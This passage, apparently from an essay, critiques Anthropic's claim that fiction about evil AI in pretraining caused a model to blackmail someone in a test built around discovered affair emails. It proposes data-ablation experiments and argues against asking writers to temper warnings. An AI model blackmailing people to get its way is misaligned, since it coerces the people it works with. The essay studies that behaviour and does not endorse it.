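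The first of these alternatives is especially plausible because of how the test was built. In thrillers, an affair mentioned early usually matters later. A model that has learned to predict plots would have learned this pattern too, whether the character who finds the emails is a computer or a clerk. One reader defended Anthropic, arguing that the success of the good stories at least shows that pretraining matters and makes the company's explanation credible. That seems right, but it supports a weaker claim than the one in the headline.

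Researchers could test the headline by training three more models. The first would learn from text that leaves out fiction about AI but keeps the safety papers and news. The second would keep the fiction but leave out the papers and news, and the third would leave out stories of human blackmail. Tice and colleagues paid about $35,000 a model, so three would cost about $105,000. Models of that size couldn't handle the full blackmail test, but they could answer the two-choice questions. A large company could repeat the experiment with a model that can send emails.

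It would also help to know how much of the training text shows AI as evil. Maynard's count of films isn't enough to determine this, because a model learns from plot summaries, reviews and arguments about films, and people may write far more about *The Terminator* than about a gentle film that few people saw.

Marginal Revolution's *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) drew a lesson for writers from Anthropic's claim, arguing that a positive view of the world had never been more valuable to society. The forum essay raises the concern that such reasoning pressures people to stop criticising AI companies. It points out that most science-fiction writers had no idea that anyone would train a machine on their work, and that a company that builds a dangerous model from their stories is responsible for the result.

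On present evidence, asking people to write fewer warnings would be a poor remedy even if the hypothesis is true. Removing nearly all discussion of AI helped the small models much less than adding good examples did, and developers can produce those examples themselves, as Anthropic did.
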